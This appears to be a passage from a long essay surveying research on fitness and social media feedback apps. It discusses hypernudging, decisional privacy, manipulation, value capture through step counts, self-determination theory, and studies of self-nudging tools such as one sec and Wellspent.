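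Yeung thinks the obvious remedy, telling people and asking for their consent, fails in practice. One study she cites estimated that a person would need 244 hours a year to read the privacy policies they come across. Notices short enough not to overwhelm people leave out information they need. Companies also can't describe every purpose in advance, because they collect data for uses they haven't thought of yet.

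Yeung adds that agreeing to share data is not the same as agreeing to be deceived. If the woman lets the app record her heart rate, she has not agreed to let it use that data to find her weak moments. The company would need to ask for that separately. Yeung imagines a cafeteria sign explaining that the healthier dishes are at the front because customers are more likely to choose them there. Such a sign might answer the objection that the nudge is manipulative, but she expects it to weaken the nudge, which experiments could test.

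Yeung bases the claim that hypernudges are extraordinarily powerful mostly on how they work. A prompt that learns will plausibly do better than one that doesn't, but the difference could still be only a few more people in a hundred going for a walk.

### Interference nobody asked for

The philosopher Marjolein Lanzing applies Yeung's idea to self-tracking. She says three features separate hypernudges from ordinary nudges. Hypernudges update continually, using live data from many sources. They use predictions of what a person will do and immediate feedback on whether the last attempt worked. They are also hidden, because most users don't notice them and don't know what the company behind them wants.

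Lanzing argues that these features make it very hard to meet the conditions Thaler set out in 2015 for good nudges. Thaler said that a nudge should be transparent and never misleading, that opting out should be as easy as possible, and that there should be good reason to think the nudge helps the person nudged. Users of many hypernudging services can't opt out without giving up the service. Sometimes users also lose options. If software picks ten posts out of a hundred, the user never learns what the other ninety were.

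Her main claim is that such apps violate two kinds of privacy. Informational privacy is control over who has access to facts about us. Decisional privacy is freedom from unwanted interference in our decisions, including unwanted comment. What counts as unwanted depends on the relationship. A woman's partner may comment on how she brings up their children, but her boss may not, even if both know the same facts.

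In one of Lanzing's examples, an algorithm advises a user to drink less and recommends three self-help books, three nearby doctors and several insurance policies. The user can still live as she pleases, so she hasn't immediately lost her autonomy. But a company with something to sell has intervened in a decision about her health, where Lanzing thinks we don't reasonably expect commercial interference. The two violations reinforce each other, since data about past decisions helps the company interfere in the next one, which produces new data.

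Unlike ordinary privacy complaints, decisional privacy explains why the woman can object even if her data stay secret. Suppose the step-counting company encrypts everything and never shares her data with anyone. It can still use them to target her when she is feeling low.

The claim about expectations is the weak point. People have long paid gyms, personal trainers and slimming clubs to interfere with their health decisions. Lanzing herself says that most people wear trackers for the personalised feedback, and someone who buys a device to prompt her to move more has little reason to object when it does so.

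Lanzing replies that consent means little when people don't know what they are agreeing to. This reply works for only some kinds of feedback. The woman plainly invited her app to comment on her step count, but not to time prompts to her moods or suggest insurance. So it seems better to ask whether she invited this company to influence this decision by this method than to condemn commercial tracking apps in general.

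### Apps that have to make money

In *Between Empowerment and Manipulation*, Sax (2021) describes using Garmin Connect, an app that receives data from the Garmin fitness bracelet he bought when he began his research. Its Insights feature compared his behaviour with his own past behaviour and with that of other users. One message predicted that he would take only 5,600 steps that day and suggested a walk in the coming hours. According to another, 67% of people of his age and sex had slept more than he had in the past month. The app also kept adjusting his daily step goal, without disclosing exactly how.

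Some of the advice linked to further tips on the web pages of an American clinic's wellness institute. The pages carried a banner for an online shop whose products included a discounted steel mug. Nothing marked the links as advertising. Sax presumes they were advertising because Garmin listed the institute as a partner, but he could not find out what the arrangement between the two was.

He calls this "proto-hypernudging", because the app personalised the content of its messages but apparently not their look or tone. He expected companies to personalise those too, and Google already offered developers tools to change an app's appearance for particular groups of users and watch the results in real time.

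Sax doesn't think that making a profit from health advice is manipulative. On his definition, manipulation has four elements, and all of them must be present:

- Someone intentionally interferes with another person's decision-making.
- They do so for their own ends, and either disregard the other person's real interests or serve them only as a means.
- They target a characteristic that they can exploit, such as a bias or a worry.
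- They don't announce or emphasise what they are doing.

Commercial motive is relevant mainly to the second element. Most popular health apps are free to start with and earn money later from upgrades, advertising or sales. They therefore need people to keep coming back, and their designers measure success by how long users stay, how much they do in the app and how many end up paying. Sax argues that any connection between spending more time in a health app and better health is accidental. Some people with eating disorders find the calorie counter MyFitnessPal helpful, but in others it can trigger problematic eating habits, and getting those people to use it more would be harmful. He also cites interviews with Australian women, some of whom said that food-tracking apps left them frustrated, guilty or afraid of becoming too controlled.

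Sax argues that we can't rely on the market to remove apps that don't help users, because a company only has to convince users that it is serving their interests. This seems right for benefits that are hard to see. Few people can tell whether they would be healthier without an app, even though they can tell whether it counts their steps.

His argument shows that the makers of these apps have a standing incentive to manipulate users, but not that any particular app does so. The steps prediction he received may have been well meant and useful. The links to the shop are more suspicious because they used the credibility of the health advice to send him there.

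### What divides the two sides

Defenders of personalised nudging can use Yeung's own comparison with Google Maps to argue against her. Sunstein's standard example of a nudge is a GPS device, which is almost the same as Google Maps. It updates continually, it makes predictions, and few drivers could explain how it chooses a route. Yet hardly anyone feels that it controls their life, because the driver chooses the destination. So continual updating can't be objectionable in itself.

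Sax accepts that personalisation can also make a nudge fit the user's own goals better. A running app that has a user's injury history can plan her training to reduce her risk of getting hurt, and a person trying to lose weight might welcome a message when she usually wants a snack. Saghai worries that a campaign which merely nudges most people may control a more vulnerable group. A company with good data could find that group and leave it alone, but it could also use the same data to find the people who are easiest to influence.

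Much depends on whether a series of nudges stays easy to resist. Suppose the woman turns down nine prompts out of ten. If the app sends one every evening and her decisions are independent, the chance that she turns down all thirty in a month is about 4%. She would go out only about three times and may be glad she did, so this alone is not sinister. But the software learns from those three evenings. Saghai judges a policy by how easily an average person could resist it, whereas a hypernudge can target the hours when this person resists least. We should instead ask how easily she can refuse at the moment the app has picked. A single switch that turns off the prompts would help a great deal, because she could use it at a time when she finds it easier to resist and would not have to refuse every night.

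The comparison with GPS also assumes that the user sets the goal. If the woman asks to reach 8,000 steps a day by the summer and the app works out a gradual increase, it has chosen only the route. But the app chooses the destination if she says nothing and it derives a target from her past behaviour. Most people are probably somewhere in between, saying they want to get fitter and leaving the app to turn this into a number. That is reasonable if they would accept the number once they knew how it was set, but they can't know this if the company doesn't disclose it, as with Garmin in Sax's example.

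Defenders can fairly say that profit is no objection when the company earns money by giving users what they asked for. The critics' worry applies when the company's interests differ from the user's. This happens once a user walks every evening out of habit, without looking at her phone. The app has served its health purpose, but her falling use makes her look like a customer the company is about to lose. A system that optimises for use will then send her more prompts just when she has stopped needing them.

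## Value capture: when a score replaces the user's aims

A company could change what the woman cares about by sending her the plain score, "6,200 of 10,000", every evening, even if it had no wish to keep her hooked. The score still looks like the least worrying of the five messages, because it is true and relevant, hides nothing and is easy to ignore.

In *Value Capture*, the philosopher Nguyen (2024) describes a relative who went on a long European holiday with two old friends, John and Shelley. She was hoping for museums, operas and long dinners, but John and Shelley wore Fitbits. They wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't met their daily goals. Nguyen guesses that they never decided that steps matter more than art or friendship, and that the step count was just clearer than anything else they cared about.

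He calls this value capture, and says that it happens when:

1. a person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still taking shape;
2. their surroundings offer an explicit version of some value, usually one that is simplified, standardised or numerical; and
3. that version, unmodified, comes to dominate their reasoning in the relevant part of life.

Someone can take a score into account without being captured by it, because value capture requires the score to dominate their decisions. Suppose a student wants to work for immigration reform and knows that a well-known law school would give her influence. She pays attention to the rankings but isn't captured by them, because she would accept a lower-ranked school that taught her how to be an activist.

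Value capture can happen without a manipulator, and people can enter into it knowingly and voluntarily. Many people buy a Fitbit because they expect the numbers to motivate them. In Nguyen's terms, a person who adopts the numbers as her values has outsourced the work of deciding what she values. He compares her to someone who clicks "Accept" on a phone's licence agreement. She has consented only to the whole package, and she can't change how the device counts steps.

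Consent and disclosure therefore protect users much less against value capture than against hidden influence. The step-counting app could disclose to the woman that it ignores swimming, and that people who see a daily total tend to start trying to raise it. She might read this, agree, and still skip the pool when her count was low.

### Using a score as a stand-in

Value capture varies in depth. In wholesale capture, people change how they describe their values, like someone who took up a career for joy and now says that only the money matters. In what Nguyen calls application capture, people describe their values as before but use an outside measure to judge whether they live up to them. An academic may sincerely say that she cares about truth and understanding, yet judge each of her articles by its citation count.

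Application capture is harder to notice, because asking people what they value won't reveal it. It also closely resembles the harmless practice Nguyen calls the controlled use of a proxy. People can't consult a full conception of health every time they choose between the stairs and the lift, so they need simple stand-ins, and a step count is a reasonable one. In Nguyen's example, a man who wants to feel less clumsy and broken after too much time at his laptop aims for a daily step count. After a few months he asks whether he is happier and whether his body works better. Depending on the answer, he keeps the goal, adds others or gives it up.

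A test for value capture is therefore whether the user periodically judges the score by her richer aims, and changes or drops it if it serves them badly.

Suppose the woman with 6,200 steps installed the app in March because her desk job had left her with a stiff back and little energy. She was already swimming twice a week. For three months, the app shows her only the plain score every evening. Her average rises from 5,500 steps to 9,500, but she stops swimming because an hour in the pool leaves her short of her step target.

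**With a review.** At the end of May she asks how her back is. It is worse than in March, although she has more energy and has come to like walking after dinner. She goes back to the pool, ignores the step count on swimming days, and lowers her goal to 8,000 on the others. The score dominated some of her evenings, but she still decided how to use it. She would also have passed the test if she had found that the 10,000 goal was doing her good and kept it.

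In the version without a review, she carries on in May as she did in April. If a friend asks why she walks so much, she says she wants to feel better, and she means it. But when she wonders whether she has had a good week, she counts the days on which she reached 10,000 steps. She hasn't connected her back trouble with the swims she has missed. This is application capture, and it would still be application capture if her back had improved.

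The app sent the same messages in both versions, so the plain score is neither manipulative nor a threat to autonomy in itself. Whether it undermines the user's autonomy depends on what she does with it over months, and the company has some influence over that. Showing "6,200 of 10,000" instead of "6,200" turns the figure into a mark, and Nguyen thinks trackers invite capture, without forcing it, because they present their data as a score. A company could make capture less likely by asking users every few months what they wanted from the app and whether they are getting it.

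The test needs care in three kinds of case. A woman who asks herself whether she is healthier, and answers that she must be because she has reached 10,000 steps every day since April, has only used the score to judge the score. Sedaris, who walked 60,000 steps a day, could step back and see that something had gone wrong. Owens and Cribb quote his reaction when his Fitbit died: "without the steps being counted and registered, what use were they?" He ordered a replacement anyway, and reviewing a score is not much use to someone who can't act on the result. Finally, a user who glances at her total and forgets it doesn't need to review it, because it isn't dominating her reasoning.

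### Why measures narrow what people value

A better measure, perhaps one that counts swimming, may not solve the problem. Nguyen doubts that any institutional measure would be good to adopt as a personal value, because the features that make it useful to an institution make it a bad fit for individuals.

He takes an example from the historian Theodore Porter. The English once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than in a desert. For a king who wanted to reward his soldiers equally, hides were fairer than acres, but only local people could say how big a hide was. A distant official therefore can't administer hides but can administer acres, which are the same size everywhere, whether or not anything will grow on them. Large organisations need information that people without local knowledge can collect, add up and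 compare, so they strip out whatever requires that knowledge to understand.

Steps, like acres, are easy to measure. A cheap device on anybody's wrist can count them, but no device can record the calm of paddling a canoe across a lake. A charity that wanted only to get people moving would face the same limits, so the problem doesn't require bad motives.

The argument applies less neatly to feedback apps than to law school rankings, because an app can set each user a different goal and adjust it every week, so the target need not be standardised. But a personal target of 7,350 steps is still counted in steps. This kind of personalisation changes how much of the measured activity a user should do without addressing whether that activity is the right one to measure.

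Nguyen suggests that people adopt such measures partly because numbers are easy to take in, and people tend to trust what they take in easily. Numbers also make it easier to explain oneself to others. It is simpler to say "I did 10,000 steps" than to explain why a certain walk by the river was so good. A clear goal is also pleasant in itself. Ordinary values conflict and are hard to measure. Games relieve players of this difficulty because they know exactly what to do and how well they have done it, and a score brings some of that relief into the rest of life.

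His best evidence comes from elsewhere. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied online discussions among people applying to American law schools. Before *US News and World Report* began ranking the schools, applicants had to work out what they wanted from a legal education, since one school might specialise in corporate law and another in serving its local community. Afterwards, most seemed to assume that the aim was to get into the highest-ranked school that would have them. Some of this was sensible, because employers read the rankings too. The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry describes a case with less of that complication. The United Nations published its Human Development Index with a long report explaining how crude it was. Governments largely ignored the report and became very keen to move up the index, though no concrete reward depended on it. (Prestige is a reward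 of sorts, so incentives may still have played a part.)

For trackers, Nguyen relies on the holiday example and on people who told him that they had put on a Fitbit for their health and years later found they had forgotten about their health. This shows that capture can happen, but not how often. Studies of tracker users have mostly examined whether people feel less free, but a captured user may still feel free. She may also feel no guilt or pressure, so capture differs from what psychologists call controlled motivation.

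### Values from outside

Owens and Cribb argue that the values built into wearables come from medicine and from the health and beauty industry. Prompts about heart rate and calories seem to carry a doctor's authority, and numbers make the device's judgement seem beyond dispute. Advertising adds hope, guilt and an ideal of endless self-improvement. Together, these influences can suggest that the only possible decision is to be healthier. The device gives no support to a user who would happily trade a little fitness for longer dinners with her friends.

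Nguyen says he goes further than Owens and Cribb, whom he reads as holding that trackers by and large help people deliberate but can't give them opportunities to act. But Owens and Cribb also argue that trackers may significantly undermine deliberation, depending on whether the prompts match what the user wants on reflection. A good personal trainer works this out by talking to a client and watching how she responds, and they doubt that a device can do the same. Software has become much better at conversation since they wrote in 2017, so there is now less reason for this doubt, but that doesn't affect their point about whose norms the software follows.

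One objection to both arguments is that all our values come from outside us, from parents, teachers, friends and religions. If a Fitbit's norms are suspect because somebody else made them, so are nearly all our values.

Nguyen accepts that people take on values from others. A friend taught him to love jazz by telling him what to listen for, and at first he heard it her way. Over the years he worked out what moved him. He thinks she would have been disappointed if, after a decade, he still valued exactly what she did. In value capture, by contrast, a person takes on an outside value without adapting it to her own life.

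Nguyen explains why adapting matters with an idea from the philosopher Elijah Millgram. We try out a goal and treat our interest or boredom as evidence about whether it suits us. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he adopted the usual aim of getting up harder and harder climbs, and was miserable. He switched to looking for elegant climbs and doing them with as much control as he could, and came home from climbing trips happy and rested. A person who sticks to the aim she was given doesn't use this evidence and is likely to end up with values that fit her badly.

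This answers the objection for jazz and climbing, but adapting a value isn't always an improvement. A woman might keep the Sabbath exactly as her grandparents did. The rule governs her Saturdays completely, and she has adopted it from outside without adapting it to her own context, which meets the short form of Nguyen's definition of value capture. Yet she may have thought hard about it and concluded that a day of rest she could rearrange to suit herself would be worth much less. It would be strange to say that she doesn't govern herself. Like the user who reviews her step count, she has judged the rule by what she cares about, and that seems more important than whether she then changed it.

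Nguyen is unsure whether value capture is a loss of autonomy. In the abstract of Nguyen (2024), he writes that captured people outsource "a core process of our autonomy", but in a footnote he says that autonomy is the explanation of the harm he is most undecided about. After reading feminist work on how much even autonomous people owe to others, he gave up an earlier version that relied on this explanation. His main argument is that tailored values make for better lives, which would hold even if autonomy had no value in itself.

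His two kinds of capture affect autonomy differently. A man who knows he has been captured wholesale and is glad of it acts on aims he endorses. His life may be narrower than it could have been, but on many accounts of autonomy he is governing himself. Application capture is the clearer loss of autonomy. The woman who skips the pool wants a healthy back, but day after day she acts on a criterion she would reject if she compared it with that aim.

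### When capture does people good

Ridge (2021), in *The Value of Value Capture*, a response to Nguyen's earlier work on games, argued that capture can make a life go better because it replaces subtle values with cruder ones. His main example is a person who enjoys wine and would ideally drink in moderation, but who has a high risk of alcoholism. She would enjoy any single drink, and it is very unlikely to ruin her, so each one seems reasonable. But if each drink had a one in a thousand chance of starting a relapse, a thousand drinks would have about a 63% chance of doing so.

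Ridge says that "the wrong values" can mean inaccurate values or values that make a person's life go worse, and that Nguyen's criticism moves from the first meaning to the second. A person with a drinking problem would do better to believe that she must never drink, even though, according to Ridge, that belief is false. An app such as Nomo, which counts sobriety to the minute and awards chips at milestones, may help her keep that belief.

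She may not need a false belief. If abstaining is her wisest policy, then "I should never drink" is true as a statement about what she should do, even if a luckier person could drink safely. But Ridge is right about the structure of the problem, and it applies to walking too. Missing one walk makes no noticeable difference to anybody's health, but a woman who reasons that way every evening will go all year without walking, so she needs a rule that she doesn't reconsider each evening.

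A rule like that doesn't require capture. She can follow it without question in the evenings and still review it at the end of May. A review is more dangerous for the drinker, because three good months may look to her like proof that she can handle a glass of wine. She might sensibly skip it or leave it to a doctor. So failing the test is a sign that a measure has taken over, but it doesn't settle whether this is bad for the person. Nguyen would probably agree, since he wrote in 2024 that capture isn't always wrong and described it as a trade-off.

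### Scores in games and in institutions

In his 2026 book, *The Score*, Nguyen asks why the scores that spoil work and education are so enjoyable in games. According to a 99% Invisible podcast episode about the book, also called *The Score*, he answers that players are in charge. They take on the desire to win for an evening, often because they want an interesting struggle. They can drop that desire afterwards, whereas an employee who abandons her performance targets may lose her job.

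Being able to quit a step counter without a penalty is not enough to protect its wearer from value capture, as Sedaris found. That freedom makes the counter seem like a game, at least until an employer or insurer starts rewarding her for the count. But a chess game also ends, which makes it easy to stop caring about the result, whereas a step counter starts again at midnight for as long as she wears it.

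In the book, Nguyen also describes catching himself being captured. He keeps thinking he should cut his son's screen time, though he knows it is a poor measure. His own screen time once shot up because he was reading two translations of Kant on a tablet. His son might spend an hour watching mindless videos or building elaborate machines in Minecraft, and the device records an hour either way. So understanding value capture, or even having named it, does not reliably protect a person from it.

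Nguyen's practical advice is modest. People can keep some ironic distance from a measure, and they can design their own where they have the power to. The students in one of his classes now decide together how he will grade them. An app could do something similar by letting users choose what to count before it shows them a total. Nguyen promises in the book's subtitle to explain how to stop playing somebody else's game, but he admits, "It's incredibly hard, and I don't have a great answer here" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *Book Review*).

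### Acting for reasons that are not one's own

Social media feeds can undermine autonomy in nearly the opposite way to a step counter, which offers the same aim every day. They supply a stream of reasons that have little to do with what a person has set out to do. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues that this is wrong whether or not we call it manipulation. He thinks a company needs to justify itself if its feed predictably puts users' autonomy at risk and it could have refrained. He compares this to exposing people to asbestos, which is wrong even if we can't show who will fall ill.

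In his main example, Alice has decided to spend her free evenings learning French. She opens her feed and sees many photographs of her friends at parties. She begins to feel that her life is dull. An advertisement for concert tickets then appears, and she buys two, for a band she vaguely likes. An algorithm that maximises clicks and time on the site produced this sequence without anyone planning it. It had learned that users like Alice respond to such advertisements after such photographs, especially in the evening.

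Graff thinks autonomy has two conditions, and that feeds threaten both. First, a person must be able to act for considerations that really count in favour of what she does. Someone who acts on a fake news story, or on an irrational fear that an advertiser has targeted, is acting for a non-reason. Second, her reasons must fit her wider commitments and plans. A concert may be a good reason for Alice to go out, but if she acts on it only because of a passing insecurity, it is unconnected to what she has decided to do with her evenings.

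Explaining the feed to her would help with the first condition more than the second. Suppose a note under the advertisement says that her activity suggests an interest in going out more. If she thinks it over and agrees, she is responding to a reason. But if the feed gives her a similar reason every evening, she still won't learn French.

Graff gives a good reason why a friend's invitations don't threaten autonomy as a feed's might: a friend doesn't monitor how long Alice lingers over each photograph, or try again every time she is feeling low. On his account, the damage comes from a pattern of evenings that she never chose, and a single concert hardly matters. Whether feeds produce such patterns is an empirical question. Graff offers his examples as illustrations, and notes that research on social media and self-esteem has had mixed results.

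A harder problem is that plans can be mistaken. Perhaps Alice took up French because she was lonely, and the concerts are what she needed. Graff allows for this, since he thinks autonomous people revise their commitments in light of experience, but he needs a way to tell revising a plan from drifting away from it. A review like the one in May would help. Alice has revised her plan if she looks back after three months and thinks the concerts were worth more to her than the French, but she has drifted if she can't say how she spent the evenings.

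Graff's second condition also misses some of the people Nguyen worries about. John and Shelley's decisions fitted together very well, because nearly all of them were meant to raise the step count.

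## Feedback as support for self-regulation

Alice meant to spend her evenings learning French but bought concert tickets instead. She might have welcomed an app that reminded her to study. Many people have similar trouble. In *„Gesund gestupst“ durch Gesundheits-Apps?*, Maier-Rigaud and Böning (2018) surveyed 207 students at two German universities, and 80% agreed that they had at some point felt they were using their phones more than they wanted to.

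The best case for feedback apps starts from this gap between what people want on reflection and what they do. A woman who wants to walk more may not realise how little she walks until she sees her step count. If she forgets to walk, a reminder helps. If she opens Instagram without thinking, an app can make her wait a few seconds first. On most accounts of autonomy, someone who keeps acting against aims she endorses is governing herself badly, so an app that helps her act on those aims increases her autonomy.

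Maier-Rigaud and Böning describe this as helping a higher-order preference win over a craving. Among the 15 people they interviewed, one former user of the training app Freeletics thought that its repeated reminders strengthened a person's willpower. Another man hardly ever went running without his app, and had paid about four euros for feedback on the whole of each run. This reliance need not make him less autonomous, since people who need glasses to read are no less autonomous for wearing them, and he seems to regard the app in much the same way. The comparison would fail if the app began to determine his reasons for running, because glasses don't determine what people read.

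### Motives, from pressure to enjoyment

Much of the psychology behind this case comes from Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory, which holds that people have three basic psychological needs. *Designing for Motivation, Engagement and Wellbeing in Digital Experience* (Peters, Calvo and Ryan, 2018) describes these as autonomy (acting willingly and in line with one's goals and values), competence (feeling capable) and relatedness (feeling connected to others). The theory predicts that people will be better motivated and feel better when they can satisfy these needs.

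It also arranges motives by how far a person experiences them as her own. The woman with 6,200 steps could take the same evening walk from any of these:

- **External regulation.** Her insurer gives her a discount for it.
- **Introjected regulation.** She would feel guilty or ashamed if she stayed in.
- **Identified regulation.** She wants a healthy back and thinks walking will help.
- **Integrated regulation.** Being active fits with the rest of what she values and the kind of person she takes herself to be.
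- **Intrinsic motivation.** She likes walking.

Discounts and guilt are controlled motives, and the rest are autonomous. So an action can be autonomous without being fun. Someone who hates flossing but does it because she wants to keep her teeth is acting autonomously.

Autonomy also doesn't mean independence. Peters and colleagues point out that people can willingly give up control, so a runner who asks an app to plan her training may be as autonomous as one who plans it herself. They also cite a meta-analysis of 184 studies on health, in which patients in settings that supported their autonomy tended to have their needs better met, which in turn predicted better health. This doesn't prove that the settings caused the better health, since patients who are already doing well may find their doctors more supportive.

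### Informing and controlling

According to the theory, people can experience the same feedback as informing, if it helps them see how they are doing, or as controlling, if they feel it as pressure to do what somebody else wants. The woman might read "6,200 of 10,000" as meaning that she has a longish walk left if she feels like it, or it might feel like a mark from a teacher. Her reaction will depend largely on who chose the 10,000 and what happens if she ignores it.

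One man whom Maier-Rigaud and Böning interviewed thought that fitness apps use guilt as a basic strategy. To him, "You can do more" and "Why are you so lazy?" were the same statement in different words. Self-determination theory suggests that the wording matters, because a friendlier version is easier to take as encouragement. But if he hears an accusation in both, both will feel controlling, so a company can't fix this just by rewording the message.

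The best-known evidence is about rewards. In a typical experiment, researchers give people an interesting puzzle and promise some of them a reward. Later they let everyone do as they like and see who carries on with the puzzle. Deci, Richard Koestner and Ryan pooled 128 studies in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999). Rewards reduced this free-choice motivation whether people got them for working on the task (d = −0.40), for finishing it (−0.36) or for doing it well (−0.28).

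Here d is the difference between the rewarded and unrewarded groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals' scores vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, −0.40 means that about two thirds of the unrewarded people were more motivated than the average rewarded person. Rewards had less effect on how interesting people said they found the task (−0.15 when the reward was for working on it and −0.17 when it was for finishing it). Positive feedback raised both free-choice motivation and interest.

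In 1994 Judy Cameron and David Pierce published a meta-analysis in which the undermining effect was minimal. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001) replied in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* that this analysis was seriously flawed, but the effect is modest even on their own figures.

It is also unclear how these results apply to apps. An insurer's discount is much like the rewards in the experiments, but a badge is both a reward and feedback that the user has done well. And if the woman never enjoyed walking, a reward can't reduce her enjoyment. The results do suggest one way an app could work in September and fail by spring. She starts walking for the badges, comes to enjoy the walks less, and stops when she tires of the badges.

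The finding about positive feedback seems to conflict with control theory, which says that bad news prompts people to act. Both could be right, because they concern different effects of feedback. Learning that she is 3,800 steps short may prompt the woman to go for a walk tonight, while learning that she has done well may make her enjoy walking more over the following months.

### Asking the question at each level

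Peters and colleagues developed METUX (Motivation, Engagement and Thriving in User Experience), a model for applying self-determination theory to technology. Designers using the model assess, separately at several levels, whether a product meets or frustrates each psychological need, whereas designers often ask only whether people enjoy using a product.

For a step counter, the interface level concerns the screen and settings, which the woman may find clear and easy to change. The task level concerns counting steps, which she may also find satisfying. The behaviour level concerns exercise itself, and she may love the app without feeling any more willing to walk. The next level is her life as a whole, including her friends and her sleep. The model also covers the product's effects on society and the decision to adopt it, which goes badly if an employee installs it only because her boss insists.

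Distinguishing the levels helps explain how an app can please people and still be bad for them. David Sedaris's Fitbit gave him up to 60,000 small successes a day at the level of the task, while the walking took over much of his life. Peters and colleagues call technologies addictive if they satisfy needs at one level and frustrate them at another. This definition seems too broad, since it would include a pleasant calendar app that leaves its user feeling overwhelmed by her week. But the mismatch is still worth looking for.

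They also describe an experiment on an exercise game, in which researchers switched a feature designed to support autonomy on or off. With the feature on, people enjoyed the game more and were keener to play again, and the data suggested that this was because they felt more autonomous. Designers can use such results, but METUX relies largely on questionnaires, so it measures perceived autonomy. A user whose only remaining aim is to reach a step count might still give positive answers at every level.

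### Nudging oneself

Reijula and Hertwig (2020), in *Self-Nudging and the Citizen Choice Architect*, propose that people learn to nudge themselves. They begin with Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew the Sirens' song would overpower him. Most of their examples are gentler. Someone who eats too much chocolate spread can keep the jar in the fridge, so that she has to wait before she can spread it and has time to reconsider. To nudge herself, a person has to understand how her surroundings affect her behaviour and know a way to change them.

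Reijula and Hertwig argue that this avoids the main objections to nudging, because no outsider bypasses the person's judgement and she decides how hard the nudge will be to undo. They think ordinary self-control is no longer enough because companies have become so good at designing surroundings that exploit people's desires, not because people have less willpower than they used to.

They present their examples as illustrations, not as tested policies. Other researchers have since tested a commercial app called one sec, which works rather like the chocolate spread in the fridge. The user chooses target apps, such as Instagram. Whenever she tries to open one, a pop-up shows her a message, makes her wait briefly and lets her decide not to open the app.

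Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023), in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, followed 280 users for six weeks. On average, users closed the target app in 36% of their attempts to open it. By the end of the six weeks, they were also making 37% fewer attempts than in the first week. Grüning and colleagues put the total fall in openings at 57%. Users also reported greater satisfaction with how they used the apps.

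These are large changes, but the study compared people with their own first week, not with a control group. People tend to install such an app when they are fed up with their phone habits, and some would have cut down anyway. The researchers also had ties to the product. *Stop Getting Nudged*, a 2026 article on one sec's website, describes Grüning as part of the company's team.

To find out which part of the pop-up was effective, Grüning and colleagues ran a separate online experiment with 500 people, who could watch or skip social media videos. The option to dismiss a video had the strongest effect, and the delay also helped. The message inviting people to deliberate had no detectable effect, which casts some doubt on the company's explanation that the pause works by making people think. The delay may well give some people time to think, but one sec seems to work more by providing a convenient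 way out, as a nudge would, than by giving people a reason to stop. This is no objection to the app if the user installed it for exactly this purpose.

Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024), in *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse*, studied a longer period, using records from 1,039 existing users over an average of 13.4 weeks. Users tried to open the target apps less often over time, but went ahead with a growing share of their attempts. The researchers take this to mean that people were opening apps more intentionally, but it could also mean that they had got used to the pop-up and were waiting it out. When users took breaks from one sec, their use of the target apps seemed to rise, and it soon fell again when they came back. Because the researchers recruited through a banner inside one sec, they would have missed people who had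 already deleted it.

A randomised trial gives better evidence that tools like this change behaviour. In *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App*, Mertens, Brockmeier and colleagues (2026) divided 70 iPhone users into a control group and a group that used Wellspent, an app in which people set their own time limits and get full-screen reminders that they can dismiss. The Wellspent group spent about 29 fewer minutes a day than the control group on the social media app each person found most problematic (95% confidence interval 16 to 43 minutes).

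But the trial lasted only three weeks, and one researcher was affiliated with the app's maker. The main outcome, a questionnaire about addictive use of social media, did not improve significantly, and neither did people's confidence that they could regulate their use. The reminders seem to have helped people do what they wanted without making them feel more capable of doing it alone.

### Stated aims and fading nudges

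One sec can keep Alice out of her feed but can't change what appears in it. *BONSAI* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to do so for the social network Bluesky. A user describes in ordinary language what she wants from a feed. Alice, for example, could ask for easy posts in French and nothing about concerts. A language model turns the description into a list of sources and rules for what to include, and the system collects posts from those sources. The model then scores each post against the user's stated preferences, and the system ranks the posts using the weights she has given to relevance, recency and popularity. She can inspect and edit the settings at each stage.

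Fifteen Bluesky users tried Bonsai over several weeks. They found new material, filtered out posts they didn't want and felt more in control, but building a feed took more effort than they were used to, and some struggled with it. Their comments also suggested combining such feeds with the usual kind. The study shows that the idea is workable, but it was too small to show that most users would make the effort. Still, companies can no longer use the excuse that clicks are the only practical guide to what people want.

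Even if an app helps, the effect may not last. In *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?*, He, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested a nudge for fitness training: short videos in which software put the user's face on the body of someone doing the exercises very well. In a one-week experiment with 28 people, the videos improved performance, while encouragement in a clone of the user's own voice had no significant effect. A four-week experiment with 31 people then compared the videos with no videos. The video group continued to perform better, but improved more slowly after two weeks.

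In interviews, participants described getting used to the videos. He and colleagues think that by then they had also adopted the fitter version of themselves as their own goal. If so, the nudge faded when it should have, according to self-determination theory, because people need less pushing towards a goal they have made their own. But the groups were small, and improvement in exercise tends to slow down anyway. A longer study, with the videos switched off at some point, would be needed to find out whether participants kept the goal without them.

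### A test for support

All this suggests that an app's feedback supports a user's self-government if she chose the goal, understands how the feedback works and can switch it off.

The mood-timed prompt would pass if the woman had knowingly asked for it and could turn it off. The pre-set goal of 10,000 steps doesn't pass until she has considered the number and decided to keep it. The optimiser's message can't pass, because nobody understands how it works.

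Some researchers apply the idea of a self-nudge more loosely. *Self‐nudging toward physical activity* (2026) gives the example of downloading an app that tracks activities and provides challenges. Someone who does this has chosen the app, but may not have chosen the challenges or know why they work. Maier-Rigaud and Böning are stricter, and don't count a pre-set reminder to go running as a self-nudge, because the provider set it up rather than the user. But the former Freeletics user rather liked such reminders. He might not have planned to exercise, but would see the notification and think, why not? Feedback that isn't a self-nudge can therefore be welcome and innocent, though it has to be defended on other grounds.

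The condition about switching off needs some care. Odysseus would have drowned if he had been able to untie himself, and a bedtime limit that a user can cancel with one tap at midnight may not help her much. It seems enough that she can cancel it when she is thinking clearly, for instance if changes only take effect the next morning. This question hardly arises for one sec or Wellspent, since their users can always tap through.

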